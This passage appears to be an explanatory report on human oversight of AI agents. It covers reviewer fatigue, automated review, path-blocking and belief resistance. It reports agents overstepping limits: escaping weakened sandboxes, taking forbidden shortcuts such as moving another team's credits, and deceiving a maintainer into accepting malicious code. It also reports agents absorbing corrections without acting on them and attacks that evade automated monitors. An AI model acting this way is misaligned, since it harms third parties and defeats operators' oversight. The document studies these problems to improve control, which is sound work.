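The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They may have rejected many because they preferred a different approach rather than because they spotted a danger. Still, people seem to engage more with a plan they can judge as a whole than with a command late in a long series.

To find out whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers to work with the agent on a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew this was an evaluation, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check.

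The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the automated check caught 89%. Anthropic also reported how often each caught what the other missed, which is enough to reconstruct the full result:

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The automated check caught 937 commands and missed 116. A human reviewer would have caught six of those 116. The testers would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the software's, so the commands that the software missed may also have been harder for people to recognize. A company that counts its human reviewer as an independent second layer could therefore overestimate its protection.

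The testers risked nothing by making a mistake in someone else's test environment, and a developer might read more carefully when a command could destroy their own work. The comparison also omits how many harmless commands the automated check would have blocked, which matters because a check that blocked every command would score 100% but be useless.

### Why attention fails

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Research on vigilance would predict this decline, since each harmless request gives a person another reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

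But the testers missed about five-sixths of the dangerous commands even early on. Rest alone would not solve the problem, because a break that fully restored a tired tester would only bring the share caught back to 17%. The remaining misses must be due to how the agent presented the commands, the testers' lack of a stake in the result, or how well they understood the commands. Designers can change the presentation, and employers can choose reviewers who know and care about the work, so this result gives some support to the view that better design would help.

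The case for a fixed limit begins with older automation. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more an automated system can do, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is happening, so they are least prepared for the rare, difficult cases where they have to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this irony to agents.

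In the overnight move, the engineer might watch the agent copy records correctly for three hours. Because the agent rarely needs help, the engineer stops forming their own picture of the job. When the agent reports that the copy is complete, the engineer sees its conclusion before forming one, and people are more likely to agree with an answer they have already seen. Checking it requires slow, deliberate thought from someone who has spent the night clicking through routine requests. The swarm trial at Fort Campbell found little overload among its commanders, but an operator can also fail from having too little to do.

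Mitchell and colleagues argue that the damage lasts beyond the night because people who delegate a task lose the skill needed to judge it. An engineer who hasn't moved a database by hand for two years may not remember that a mismatch of 12,000 records is too large to be just duplicates. Beginners may never learn such things. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will do what its plan says, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

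The paper is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, and the evidence for lasting skill loss in people who supervise agents is still limited. Some of it comes from studies of other tasks, such as an early study of brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But exposure to agents is large. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

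One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts, and the user has to keep up with its changing plan. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often, which is consistent with adaptation but doesn't show whether they catch more faults. Researchers could test this directly by giving new and experienced users the same planted commands and comparing how many each group catches.

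### An operator's picture goes out of date

Even an alert engineer is working from the last log entry they read. An agent that makes 1,200 tool calls between 11 p.m. and 8 a.m. averages about 133 an hour. If the engineer last read the log at midnight, the agent has made roughly 267 more calls by 2 a.m. Some of those calls may have changed the plan, so a correction that made sense at midnight could refer to a step that no longer exists.

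A scheduled summary can bring the engineer up to date without requiring them to watch constantly. Suppose a summary arrives every *T* seconds and always makes a problem obvious, which cuts the engineer's response from 220 seconds to 160. In the worst case, the problem appears just after one summary and the engineer learns of it from the next. A summary is then certain to help in time only if

*T* + 160 < *W*

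where *W* is the intervention window in seconds. With a summary every half hour, the window has to be longer than 1,960 seconds, or nearly 33 minutes. That is enough for a slow fault, such as a copying process that drops a few records a minute before anyone deletes the originals. It does nothing for the 90-second window before the deletion. Even continuous summaries would be too late for that, because 160 seconds is already longer than 90.

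The contents of the summary matter as much as its timing. An agent that writes its own summary will repeat its mistakes there, and may give a misleading account of its actions or conceal failures. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's summary against the raw log. In the overnight move, every summary could open with an independent count, such as "200,000 old, 188,000 new." The engineer could also write down the expected count before seeing the real one, which would make it harder to accept the agent's conclusion out of habit.

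Training could make agents' summaries worse. If developers reward a model for approval, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the model may learn to write confident summaries that leave out awkward details. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as a possibility but don't measure it. Counts produced by ordinary software at least avoid this problem, because the software isn't trained on people's approval.

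### Eighty-one days and three days

Two incidents in July 2026 involved actions that the people running the agents noticed only afterwards.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The police did not learn of the tip until 81 days later, when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

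Most of the delay seems to have passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Ava Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that the company discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The spam label is part of the reason, since any harm from the tip would already have happened by October.

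The other incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with various models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off some of their safeguards. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainer into approving the change, but the maintainer refused.

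AISI's *Incident Report* dates the behaviour to 25–28 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began looking at the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had already gone on for up to three days. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation as it ran.

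The maintainer succeeded, but had a much easier task than the operators. The malicious code couldn't affect the project until somebody approved it, so there was no 90-second limit. The maintainer also had only one proposed change to judge, knew the project, and had full authority to reject the change. One success doesn't show how often people in that position catch such code. AISI warned that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

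Searching old logs can also miss an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a group that should have been included. That group contained an incident from January 2026, which staff found in August. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 working years. Only software can search records on that scale, though people still have to decide what to search and what counts as an incident.

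### Fewer and better-chosen requests

The simplest response is to ask people less often. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. If only those calls needed approval, the engineer would review about 10 of the agent's 1,200, though a job that mainly involves deleting records may well have more. Spending the full 220 seconds on each would take 37 minutes, compared with nearly seven hours for a quick look at all 1,200.

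Fewer requests also make each one more likely to matter. If two of the 1,200 calls are dangerous and the engineer has to review them all, the engineer should refuse one request in 600. If the harness picks out 10 calls that include both dangerous ones, the engineer should refuse one in five, and approving by reflex is no longer reasonable.

Cursor, which makes another coding tool, uses an automated reviewer to decide what people need to see. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and tells the agent why, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue. Only about 7% of conversations interrupt the user at all. Cursor's own figures show that a product can interrupt people rarely, but they don't measure whether people judge the remaining requests better.

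Mitchell and colleagues suggest grouping related actions so that a person reviews them together as one finished piece of work. They would also deliberately slow the reviewer down at important moments, for example by asking what they are assuming when they approve an action. The engineer might answer, "I am assuming that all 200,000 records reached the new system," and can then check whether they did. But users may dislike tools that make them think harder, even when those tools reduce overreliance, so vendors have little commercial reason to build them.

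Asking less often does nothing about actions that the harness wrongly considers safe, because those never reach a person at all.

### Automatic pauses and slower agents

A pause helps because nobody has to be watching when the problem begins. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into categories) that detects attempts to break out of a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, who can then take an hour to understand what happened.

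The design of a pause also determines what the user has to do next. When Claude Code's automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. This gives the user a say in sessions where something may be wrong. But the user may have been away from the work for hours, and the requests are the same kind that Anthropic's testers usually approved. A better handover would stop the agent, list what it had tried to do and give the user time to catch up before deciding.

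Slowing down the whole agent enough to stretch the 90-second window to 220 seconds would mean running it at about two-fifths of its normal speed, and the nine-hour job would take 22 hours. If the company instead delayed only the dangerous steps, with a five-minute wait before each of 10 irreversible calls, the job would take only 50 minutes longer.

A delay is useful only if the engineer uses it. Five minutes is enough time to stop the deletion if an alert shows the engineer the two record counts and when the deletion will run. Without that alert, the engineer may not notice the mismatch before the five minutes are up and the agent deletes the records. For a step that would destroy data, it is safer for the harness to treat silence as a refusal.

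Breaks and shorter shifts can reduce the supervisor's fatigue. If two engineers split the night, each would supervise for four and a half hours. The one who takes over at 3:30 would be fresher but would know less about the job, so the company would also need a reliable handover.

### Automated review

Automated review has the best measured results of any of these responses. In Anthropic's test, it blocked dangerous commands at the same rate after 50 requests as at the start of a session. It can also check every action before the agent takes it, which no person can do for hours at an agent's speed.

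Anthropic supports the experiment with data from real use. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged for closer examination, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged more harmless sessions in one mode, that mode would look safer than it was.

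Attackers can get past automated review too. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of coding sessions. The automated review missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use should be lower. But if an agent learned what the review tends to miss, its actions would resemble Apollo's attacks more than ordinary use.

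Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The overnight move is such a change, so the company would be relying on human review where a mistake matters most, even though human reviewers did far worse in the test. The advice makes sense if the person reviews a few important steps with the relevant facts in front of them, but much less sense if they have to click through 1,200 requests.

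### Counting the faults that people catch in time

None of the usage figures settles whether a person can keep up. Approval rates don't reveal how many approvals were mistakes, and interruption rates leave out the problems that nobody noticed. What matters is the share of planted faults that operators catch in time:

catch rate = faults stopped before the window closes ÷ faults planted

Anthropic's experiment comes closest, but it measured whether people refused a command that was waiting for their decision. It didn't test whether someone watching an agent would notice a fault and stop the agent within 90 seconds. A test of the overnight move could use a copy of the database and drop 12,000 records at a random point without warning the engineer. The organizers would record when the engineer noticed the fault and when the stop took effect. They would also record how often the engineer stopped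 a healthy run, because otherwise an engineer who stopped every run would get a perfect score.

The organizers should test both new and experienced operators on their usual kind of work, at different hours of a shift. Some operators would get every request and a summary written by the agent, while others would get 10 selected requests and an independent count of the records. If good design raised the catch rate from around 14% to 90% and kept it there through the night, poor design would explain most of today's lapses. If the rate stayed low under every arrangement, or still fell just as steeply with each hour, a fixed human limit would be the better explanation.

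Estimating a catch rate near 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 planted faults. If they were all planted in one engineer's work, that engineer would learn to expect them, so spreading them over, say, 20 engineers with seven each would be better. Even then, the faults would be more common than in real work, so the measured rate would probably be too high.

Companies could keep planting faults after deploying the agent. Mitchell and colleagues call such faults canaries and suggest that an engineer who misses one should get a break, a different task or more training. They also warn that employers could use the results to monitor and punish staff. An engineer who expected punishment would have a reason to stop the agent at the slightest doubt, and the catch rate would go up without the engineer understanding the agent any better.

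## Can an outcome be prevented by forbidding actions?

Even an engineer who catches every planted fault is judging one command at a time. If the company has the harness refuse the agent's delete command all night, the agent may still destroy the old customer records in another way.

This obstacle is called equivalence among actions. In its second form, two actions that look identical can have different results, so nobody can tell from the action alone whether to allow it.

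### Counting the routes

A graph can represent the problem of alternative actions exactly. Each point in the graph is a situation, such as being logged in to the old database, and each arrow is a step from one situation to another. A route is a chain of arrows from the start of the job to the outcome the company wants to prevent. To prevent it, the company has to block a set of steps, called a cut, that includes at least one step from every route.

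Suppose the agent needs three steps to destroy the old records. It logs in with one of two accounts, opens one of three programs that can reach the database, and runs one of four commands that destroy data. If every combination works, there are 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 routes.

The company then gives the agent a scheduler so that it can run slow jobs later. The agent can now give each command directly or through the scheduler, which doubles the number of routes to 48.

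| Steps the company blocks | Routes left without the scheduler | Routes left with the scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 48 |
| One of the four commands | 18 | 36 |
| Three of the four commands | 6 | 12 |
| One of the two accounts | 12 | 24 |
| Both accounts | 0 | 0 |

Blocking both accounts closes every route, and it takes less work than blocking three of the four commands, which fails if the agent tries the fourth. According to Menger's theorem, a standard result in graph theory, the smallest set of steps that blocks every route is the same size as the largest set of routes that share no steps. Every route uses one of the two accounts, so at most two routes can have no step in common, and two blocks are enough however many commands there are.

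The zero in the last column depends on the scheduler using the agent's accounts. If the scheduler runs jobs under its own account, 3 × 4 = 12 routes avoid both of the agent's accounts, and the company needs a third block. A new tool's permissions can therefore matter more than the number of routes it adds.

Routes also multiply when one tool can do the work of several. In *CostBench*, Qian, Su and colleagues (2025) tested travel-planning agents in a setting where each step has its own tool and consecutive steps can be combined into a single tool. If every run of consecutive steps has a tool, a task with *n* steps has 2^(*n*−1) routes, because at each of the *n* − 1 joins between steps the agent can either switch tools or continue with the same one. CostBench leaves out the tool that does the whole task, so there would be 15 routes through a five-step task and 127 through an eight-step one.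 Someone forbidding routes one by one would soon lack the requisite variety to block them all.

### The same command at two and at five

At 2:00 a.m., the delete command would destroy the only copies of 12,000 records. By 5:00, the agent may have copied them, and the same command would remove only duplicates. A filter that checks only the command's text cannot distinguish the two cases, so it either blocks the harmless deletion or allows the harmful one. Training cannot fix this, because the difference is in the database's contents.

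Personal data raises a similar difficulty. An agent could use the same command to send a customer's address to a delivery firm's system, where it may belong, or to an advertiser's, where it may not. Privacy scholars call the principle that data should be shared only in ways that fit its context "contextual integrity". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act doesn't address this principle adequately when agents work across people's personal and professional lives.

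A series of harmless steps can also add up to a harmful outcome. Exporting one customer record to check its format is routine, but exporting all 200,000 one at a time copies the whole database. No single export looks worse than the one before it, so a reviewer would need a running total to notice the problem.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment, foresaw that forbidding bad actions one after another might not prevent a bad outcome. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that if an AI considers X the best thing to do, and its designers add a penalty meant to exclude X, it may next choose X′, the most similar option that the penalty doesn't cover. In the entry's example, an AI has the goal of producing human happiness. Each time the designers penalize an unwanted way of producing it, the AI may move to a similar one they hadn't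 thought of.

For example, suppose the agent in the overnight move gives deleting the old records a score of 100, overwriting them 99, destroying the storage they are on 97, and waiting for the engineer 60. A penalty of 50 on deleting makes overwriting the highest-scoring option. The designers have to penalize all three harmful options before the agent will wait. In general, they have to find every harmful option that scores higher than the best acceptable one.

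They could raise the score for waiting instead. But an agent that always scored waiting above 100 would never finish the move, so the higher score should apply only when there is a good reason to wait.

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the ban covers only what the designers named. A language model may understand the purpose of a ban on deletion and apply the ban to overwriting as well. Tests can show how often models do this.

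### What agents do when a route closes

Users often want an agent to find another route when one is blocked. In CostBench, an agent has to complete its task as cheaply as possible while the environment bans tools or changes prices partway through. A permitted way to finish always remains, so the benchmark measures rerouting as a skill and involves no disobedience.

GPT-5 took exactly the cheapest route in 95.5% of five-step tasks when nothing changed. Qian and colleagues found that banning a tool lowered this rate by about 5 to 10% for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An unannounced price change lowered it far more, by about 20 and almost 40 percentage points, even though the ban altered the best route more. One likely reason is that the ban came with a message, and a clear refusal can prompt an agent to look for another route. These are 2025 models, and newer ones probably reroute better.

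*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar et al., 2026) tested 12 coding agents under restrictions like those companies use. The strictest policy limited which websites the agents could reach, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. The operating system enforced these restrictions, and the agents learned of one only when an action failed. Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible. The table shows the results for the other 82.

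| Result | No restrictions | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The restrictions hardly changed how often agents gave up quickly. The researchers read 200 restricted runs on two of the tasks to find out what the agents did instead. The typical cost of a run had roughly tripled, and the researchers attributed 97% of the increase to agents building workarounds.

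The early-stop figure is less informative than it looks because it counts only failed runs that ended among the fastest tenth for their task. An agent that tried for a while and then honestly reported that a restriction blocked it would usually count as producing a wrong solution. Nobody had told the agents to stop when they met a restriction, so much of what they did was ordinary problem-solving.

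The network limits are a good measure of how often an agent can replace a forbidden action with a permitted one. The standard solutions to 36 tasks needed resources from a total of 30 internet sites. The policy blocked 21 of those sites, but the network limits alone made only one task impossible, because a permitted site offered an equivalent in every other case.

### When the other route is forbidden

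Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested whether agents take shortcuts that a written policy forbids. Each of their seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud credits. The agent may reduce the team's usage or request an extension, but it needs the finance department's approval to take credits from another team.

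The researchers ran ten models three times on every task under eight conditions, for 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Readers can work out the counts from the reported differences between conditions.

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
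| The same, with critical stakes in existential terms | 3 |
| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

Eighteen of the 86 cases broke no rule, because the policy permitted the shortcut. For the rest, blocking the official procedure raised the shortcut rate from 1.9% to 17.6%, while higher stakes had no measurable effect. A closer review confirmed 83 of the shortcuts. In 74 of these, the agent had already tried the official procedure, and in 69 it had also opened the policy or another document that set out the limits. Ignorance of the limits is therefore unlikely to explain most of these cases, although opening a document doesn't prove that an agent understood it.

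Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, compared with 2.2% for the other eight models together. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. In one pair of runs, both agents were 500 credits short after trying the official procedure. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

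A small follow-up tested three ways to reduce the problem. With the official procedure blocked, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs on the three worst tasks. A reminder of the policy, a specific prohibition in the prompt, and an accepted way to report that the task was blocked each reduced this to 4 of 18. When the agents could file such a report, they ended 14 of the 18 runs with one. This fits Yudkowsky's argument, since the report made stopping a better option instead of making one more shortcut worse. In one run, however, the agent filed the report only after it had used the shortcut and finished the job.

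Eighteen runs are too few to rank the three remedies. The tasks were also short and had no real users or irreversible effects, so we can't assume the same rates for the overnight move.

### Real websites and a weakened sandbox

In October 2026, Anthropic reported four categories of cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In two categories, Claude worked around a restriction, either by reaching data that required payment or an access token or by getting around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. In the other two, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. The report covers cases that staff identified as unwanted, so it can't show how often Claude met a restriction and stopped properly.

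Anthropic had already disclosed more serious incidents, in which its models got into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later concluded that the models never departed from their assigned exercises, and that some tried to stop. But Claude Mythos 5 still attacked after staff edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real.

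Anthropic found incidents in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored from a later model, Mythos 5.1, and these too were attempts to finish the user's task. As in the shutdown tests, an agent may get past a restriction simply because doing so helps it finish its assigned task.

Evidence suggests that this behaviour can change quickly. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reported on a test that used a sandbox (an isolated environment for running an agent) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

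That is a large improvement, but 3.1% would still be too high for a job that runs every night. If each night carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one crossing in 30 nights would be 1 − 0.969³⁰, or about 61%. A properly built sandbox should offer far fewer opportunities to cross. But Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

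### The persistence that users want

An agent that gave up at the first locked table would be of little use for moving a database. The company wants it to try again later or copy other tables in the meantime, but not to get around a lock that the engineer put on the disputed accounts.

How an agent should respond to an obstacle depends on where the obstacle came from. A locked table may be a fault, which the agent should try to overcome. But someone with authority decided to lock the disputed accounts, and an agent that disagrees should ask that person to change the decision. The error message may be the same in both cases, so the harness could help by marking deliberate blocks and including the name of the person to ask.

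Training can teach agents to ignore the distinction. If developers reward only finished tasks, getting past a fault and getting past a decision earn the same reward. Suppose that finishing earns 1 and that stopping to report a deliberate block earns *r*. Crossing the block carries a penalty of *c* if the developers detect it, which they do with probability *q*. If crossing always lets the agent finish, it earns 1 − *qc* on average, so reporting is the better choice only if

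*qc* > 1 − *r*

With a detection rate of 10% and no reward for reporting, the penalty has to be greater than 10. If reporting earns 0.8, a penalty greater than 2 is enough. But developers can't reward every report, or the agent will learn to give up at locked tables. They need pairs of training tasks in which the same obstacle is a fault in one task and a decision in the other.

Current results suggest, but don't establish, that training can separate the two kinds of persistence. In a test that Pogorelec describes, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, which takes persistence. The same model rarely left the weakened sandbox. But neither test presented the same obstacle in both forms.

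The perfect records of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 leave a similar question open. Neither model took the shortcut even in the 42 runs where the policy permitted it, but the official procedure worked in those runs, so they lost nothing by avoiding it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had no condition in which the official procedure was blocked and the shortcut was allowed, which would have shown whether these models follow decisions or just avoid anything unusual.

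### Putting controls where the routes meet

The company can protect its records without determining what the agent has learned. It can give the agent an account that can read the old database but can't change it. All 24 routes then fail, along with any that use a destructive command nobody thought of. Deletion becomes a separate job under another account, and the engineer enables that account after comparing the two databases.

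If the agent has to delete records itself, limiting how many it can delete helps. Suppose the database allows the agent to remove or overwrite at most 500 records before an independent count. A mistake can then destroy no more than 500 records, whichever command causes it.

The company could also run the earlier check, which compares each old record with its new copy, before every kind of change instead of only before deletions. The database would then reject any command that left a customer without a complete record, so it would block the deletion at 2:00 and allow the identical one at 5:00. This solves both halves of the equivalence problem because the check depends on the action's result, not its form.

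Some harmful sequences are harder to describe this precisely. A series of individually accurate emails can leave customers with a false impression, and no count can establish whether it does. A person or another AI system has to read the messages together before the agent sends the last one.

Permission limits can make agents less successful and more expensive to run. Davidovich and colleagues found that the strictest policy lowered success across all 89 tasks by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, depending on the agent. Grok 4.5's success fell the least, but its costs rose by 167%. The researchers also cite two earlier systems that enforce rules on agents' actions. CaMeL processed 2.8 times as much text and completed somewhat fewer tasks, while Progent largely preserved the agents' usefulness.

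A company can predict much of this drop in success before it uses an agent. In the 32 tasks where the policy stopped the standard solution from working but another was possible, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. In the 50 tasks where the standard solution still worked, success hardly changed. The engineer could therefore run the company's usual migration script under the new limits and see where it fails.

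The main weakness of path-blocking is that the company can block only the routes it knows about. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files beyond it, a route the sandbox's designers presumably hadn't anticipated. But when Anthropic searched recent internal tests, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of Anthropic's own sandbox software to reach outside resources, though models did use mistakes in how staff had configured the software.

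### Why the open internet is harder

Inside its own systems, the company can list the accounts, find most of the routes, make them all pass through the database's permissions, and repair any configuration mistakes it finds. On the internet, other people add sites and services every day, and each may provide a new step with permissions that the company doesn't control. The only dependable way to block those routes is to close the company's own connection to the outside, which also ends any work that needs the internet. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this for its internal evaluations after the October findings.

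Preventing an outcome is also easier when whatever it depends on exists in only a few places. The coding agents needed software that many sites provide, so blocking 21 of 30 sites stopped almost nothing. The customer records exist only in the company's databases and backups, where a few controls can protect them. If the company fears that an agent will publish the records, it should restrict which records the agent can read, because an agent with open internet access could put the records it has read in too many places to block.

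An experiment could test whether controls at a meeting point work better than lists of forbidden actions. Researchers would have the same agents carry out the overnight move on a copy of the company's systems, with a simulated internet in half of the runs. Some runs would use a list of forbidden commands, some a restricted account, and some the rule that every customer must still have a complete record. In some runs of each type, the agent could meet its deadline only by destroying records, because the agents in *Instrumental Choices* seldom took a forbidden shortcut when the official procedure worked. The researchers would judge each run by the state of the records afterwards, whatever commands the agent had used.

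They would then add a tool that the controls' designers had never seen and repeat the runs. If the lists still protected the records as well as the other controls did, equivalence would be a smaller problem in practice than the graph suggests. If the other controls held in the closed system but failed with the simulated internet, the setting would be the limiting factor. The runs should also include ordinary faults, such as a locked table, to check that the agent can still finish the move under each control.

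## Will an agent act on a correction it believes is mistaken?

Rules built into a database protect customer records only from problems that somebody foresaw. For other problems, the engineer has to tell the agent that it is wrong, and the agent may have reason to disagree. At 2:00 a.m., the agent has several reports that the copy is complete, and it attributes the gap of 12,000 records to duplicates. The engineer types that the records are missing.

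Belief resistance occurs when an agent sticks to its own assessment despite a correction. *The Controllability Trap* points out that this can be rational. An agent that weighs evidence correctly will sometimes conclude that its operator is mistaken, and sometimes it will be right.

### Three reports against one denial

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how this happens. Suppose the agent starts with even odds that the copy is complete. The copying program, a status page and a validation report then all say that it is. If each is right 90% of the time, each multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The engineer is also right 90% of the time, so the denial divides the odds by 9:

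1 × 9 × 9 × 9 ÷ 9 = 81

Odds of 81 to 1 are a probability of 98.8%, which is correct if the reports are independent. An agent that ignored the reports because a person spoke last would wrongly lower its probability to 10%.

If all three reports rely on the same tally, which counts the records sent instead of the records received, they amount to one report, and the agent should multiply by 9 only once.

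| Stage | Chance of a complete copy, counting three reports | Chance of a complete copy, counting one source |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 50% | 50% |
| After the reports | 99.9% | 90% |
| After the engineer's denial | 98.8% | 50% |

The engineer would have to be right about 99.9% of the time to bring the first agent down to 50%. Further reports based on the same tally would raise that requirement, although they would add no information.

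Even a confident agent should wait if a mistaken deletion would do far more harm than a correct one would do good. An agent that resists corrections it believes are mistaken is most dangerous when it is overconfident and also underestimates the harm a mistaken deletion would do.

### Copies and corrupted tools

Language models make the mistake of counting copies of one report as separate evidence. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave models copies of a single news story and measured how often they accepted its claim. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of claims from one report, 62% from three copies in one outlet and 90% from copies in three outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% with one copy and 85% with ten. When a note said that the reports had one source, Gemini rejected every claim, including true ones, instead of counting the reports once.

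*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models discount exact repeats. The overnight reports are harder to recognize as copies because three different programs wrote them. Models were also more likely to adopt an error when it matched an answer they already found plausible. An agent expects to read "copy complete" at the end of a copying job. People make similar mistakes, which *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) links to research on correlation neglect.

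A single bad source can be enough to make an agent report a wrong answer. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered what three kinds of tools returned to 14 models. When the altered answer was plausible, agents passed it on in 68% of web searches, 40% of summaries written by another model and 36% of calculations. Even on questions the models had answered correctly without searching, they gave the altered answer 56% of the time. Some agents questioned the result or stated the correct answer in their reasoning, but then reported the wrong one.

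*When to Trust Tools?* (2026) found the opposite tendency in models solving maths problems, which preferred their own reasoning in more than half of their conflicts with a tool. Engineers therefore can't assume that an agent will always trust or always distrust a tool.

### Three failures that look alike

When an agent carries on after a correction, the engineer can't tell why from that alone. The agent may have misunderstood the correction, or understood it but trusted other evidence. It may also have acknowledged the correction and then replanned so that its behaviour hardly changed, which is called correction absorption.

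| What went wrong | How the agent describes the situation | What should change its tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| It misunderstood | It restates the correction wrongly or incompletely | Clearer wording |
| It trusts other evidence | It restates the correction accurately but still says the copy is probably complete | An independent count of both databases |
| It absorbed the correction | It restates the correction accurately and says it will comply | A limit enforced by outside software |

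The engineer can begin by asking what the agent is going to change and how likely it thinks it is that the copy is complete. The engineer also has to compare the planned tool calls before and after the correction, because Yang and colleagues showed that a model can express a doubt and then ignore it.

To diagnose the cause more reliably, a tester could save the run at the moment of correction and continue it several times under each of three conditions: with a clearer instruction, with the independent count, and with no further help. If only the clearer instruction changed the deletion, misunderstanding would be the best explanation. If the count changed it, the agent had been relying on bad evidence. An agent that promised to wait but planned the deletion in all three conditions would be absorbing the correction.

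Some failures involve no disagreement. In a session collected by Baumann and colleagues, a user asked a coding agent to update a README file, which describes a software project. The agent started running installation commands instead, so the user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

### Interruptions that help the agent

InterruptBench, the benchmark in *When Users Change Their Mind*, mostly tests whether an agent can understand and apply a change. The researchers started with 165 web tasks on maps, shopping and other sites, and rewrote each request to be incomplete, mistaken or too detailed. Partway through a task, the user added, revised or retracted a requirement.

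In results published in April 2026 for six models, Claude Opus 4.5 did best after a requirement was added, completing about 55% of tasks within 30 further actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about 44% and Mistral Large 3 about 23%. Most of the improvement came within the first ten actions, so extra time alone did little for the remaining tasks.

In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user gave it a different starting point. The agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong journey. This looks a lot like correction absorption, but the agent had no evidence in favour of the old starting point and nothing to gain from keeping it.

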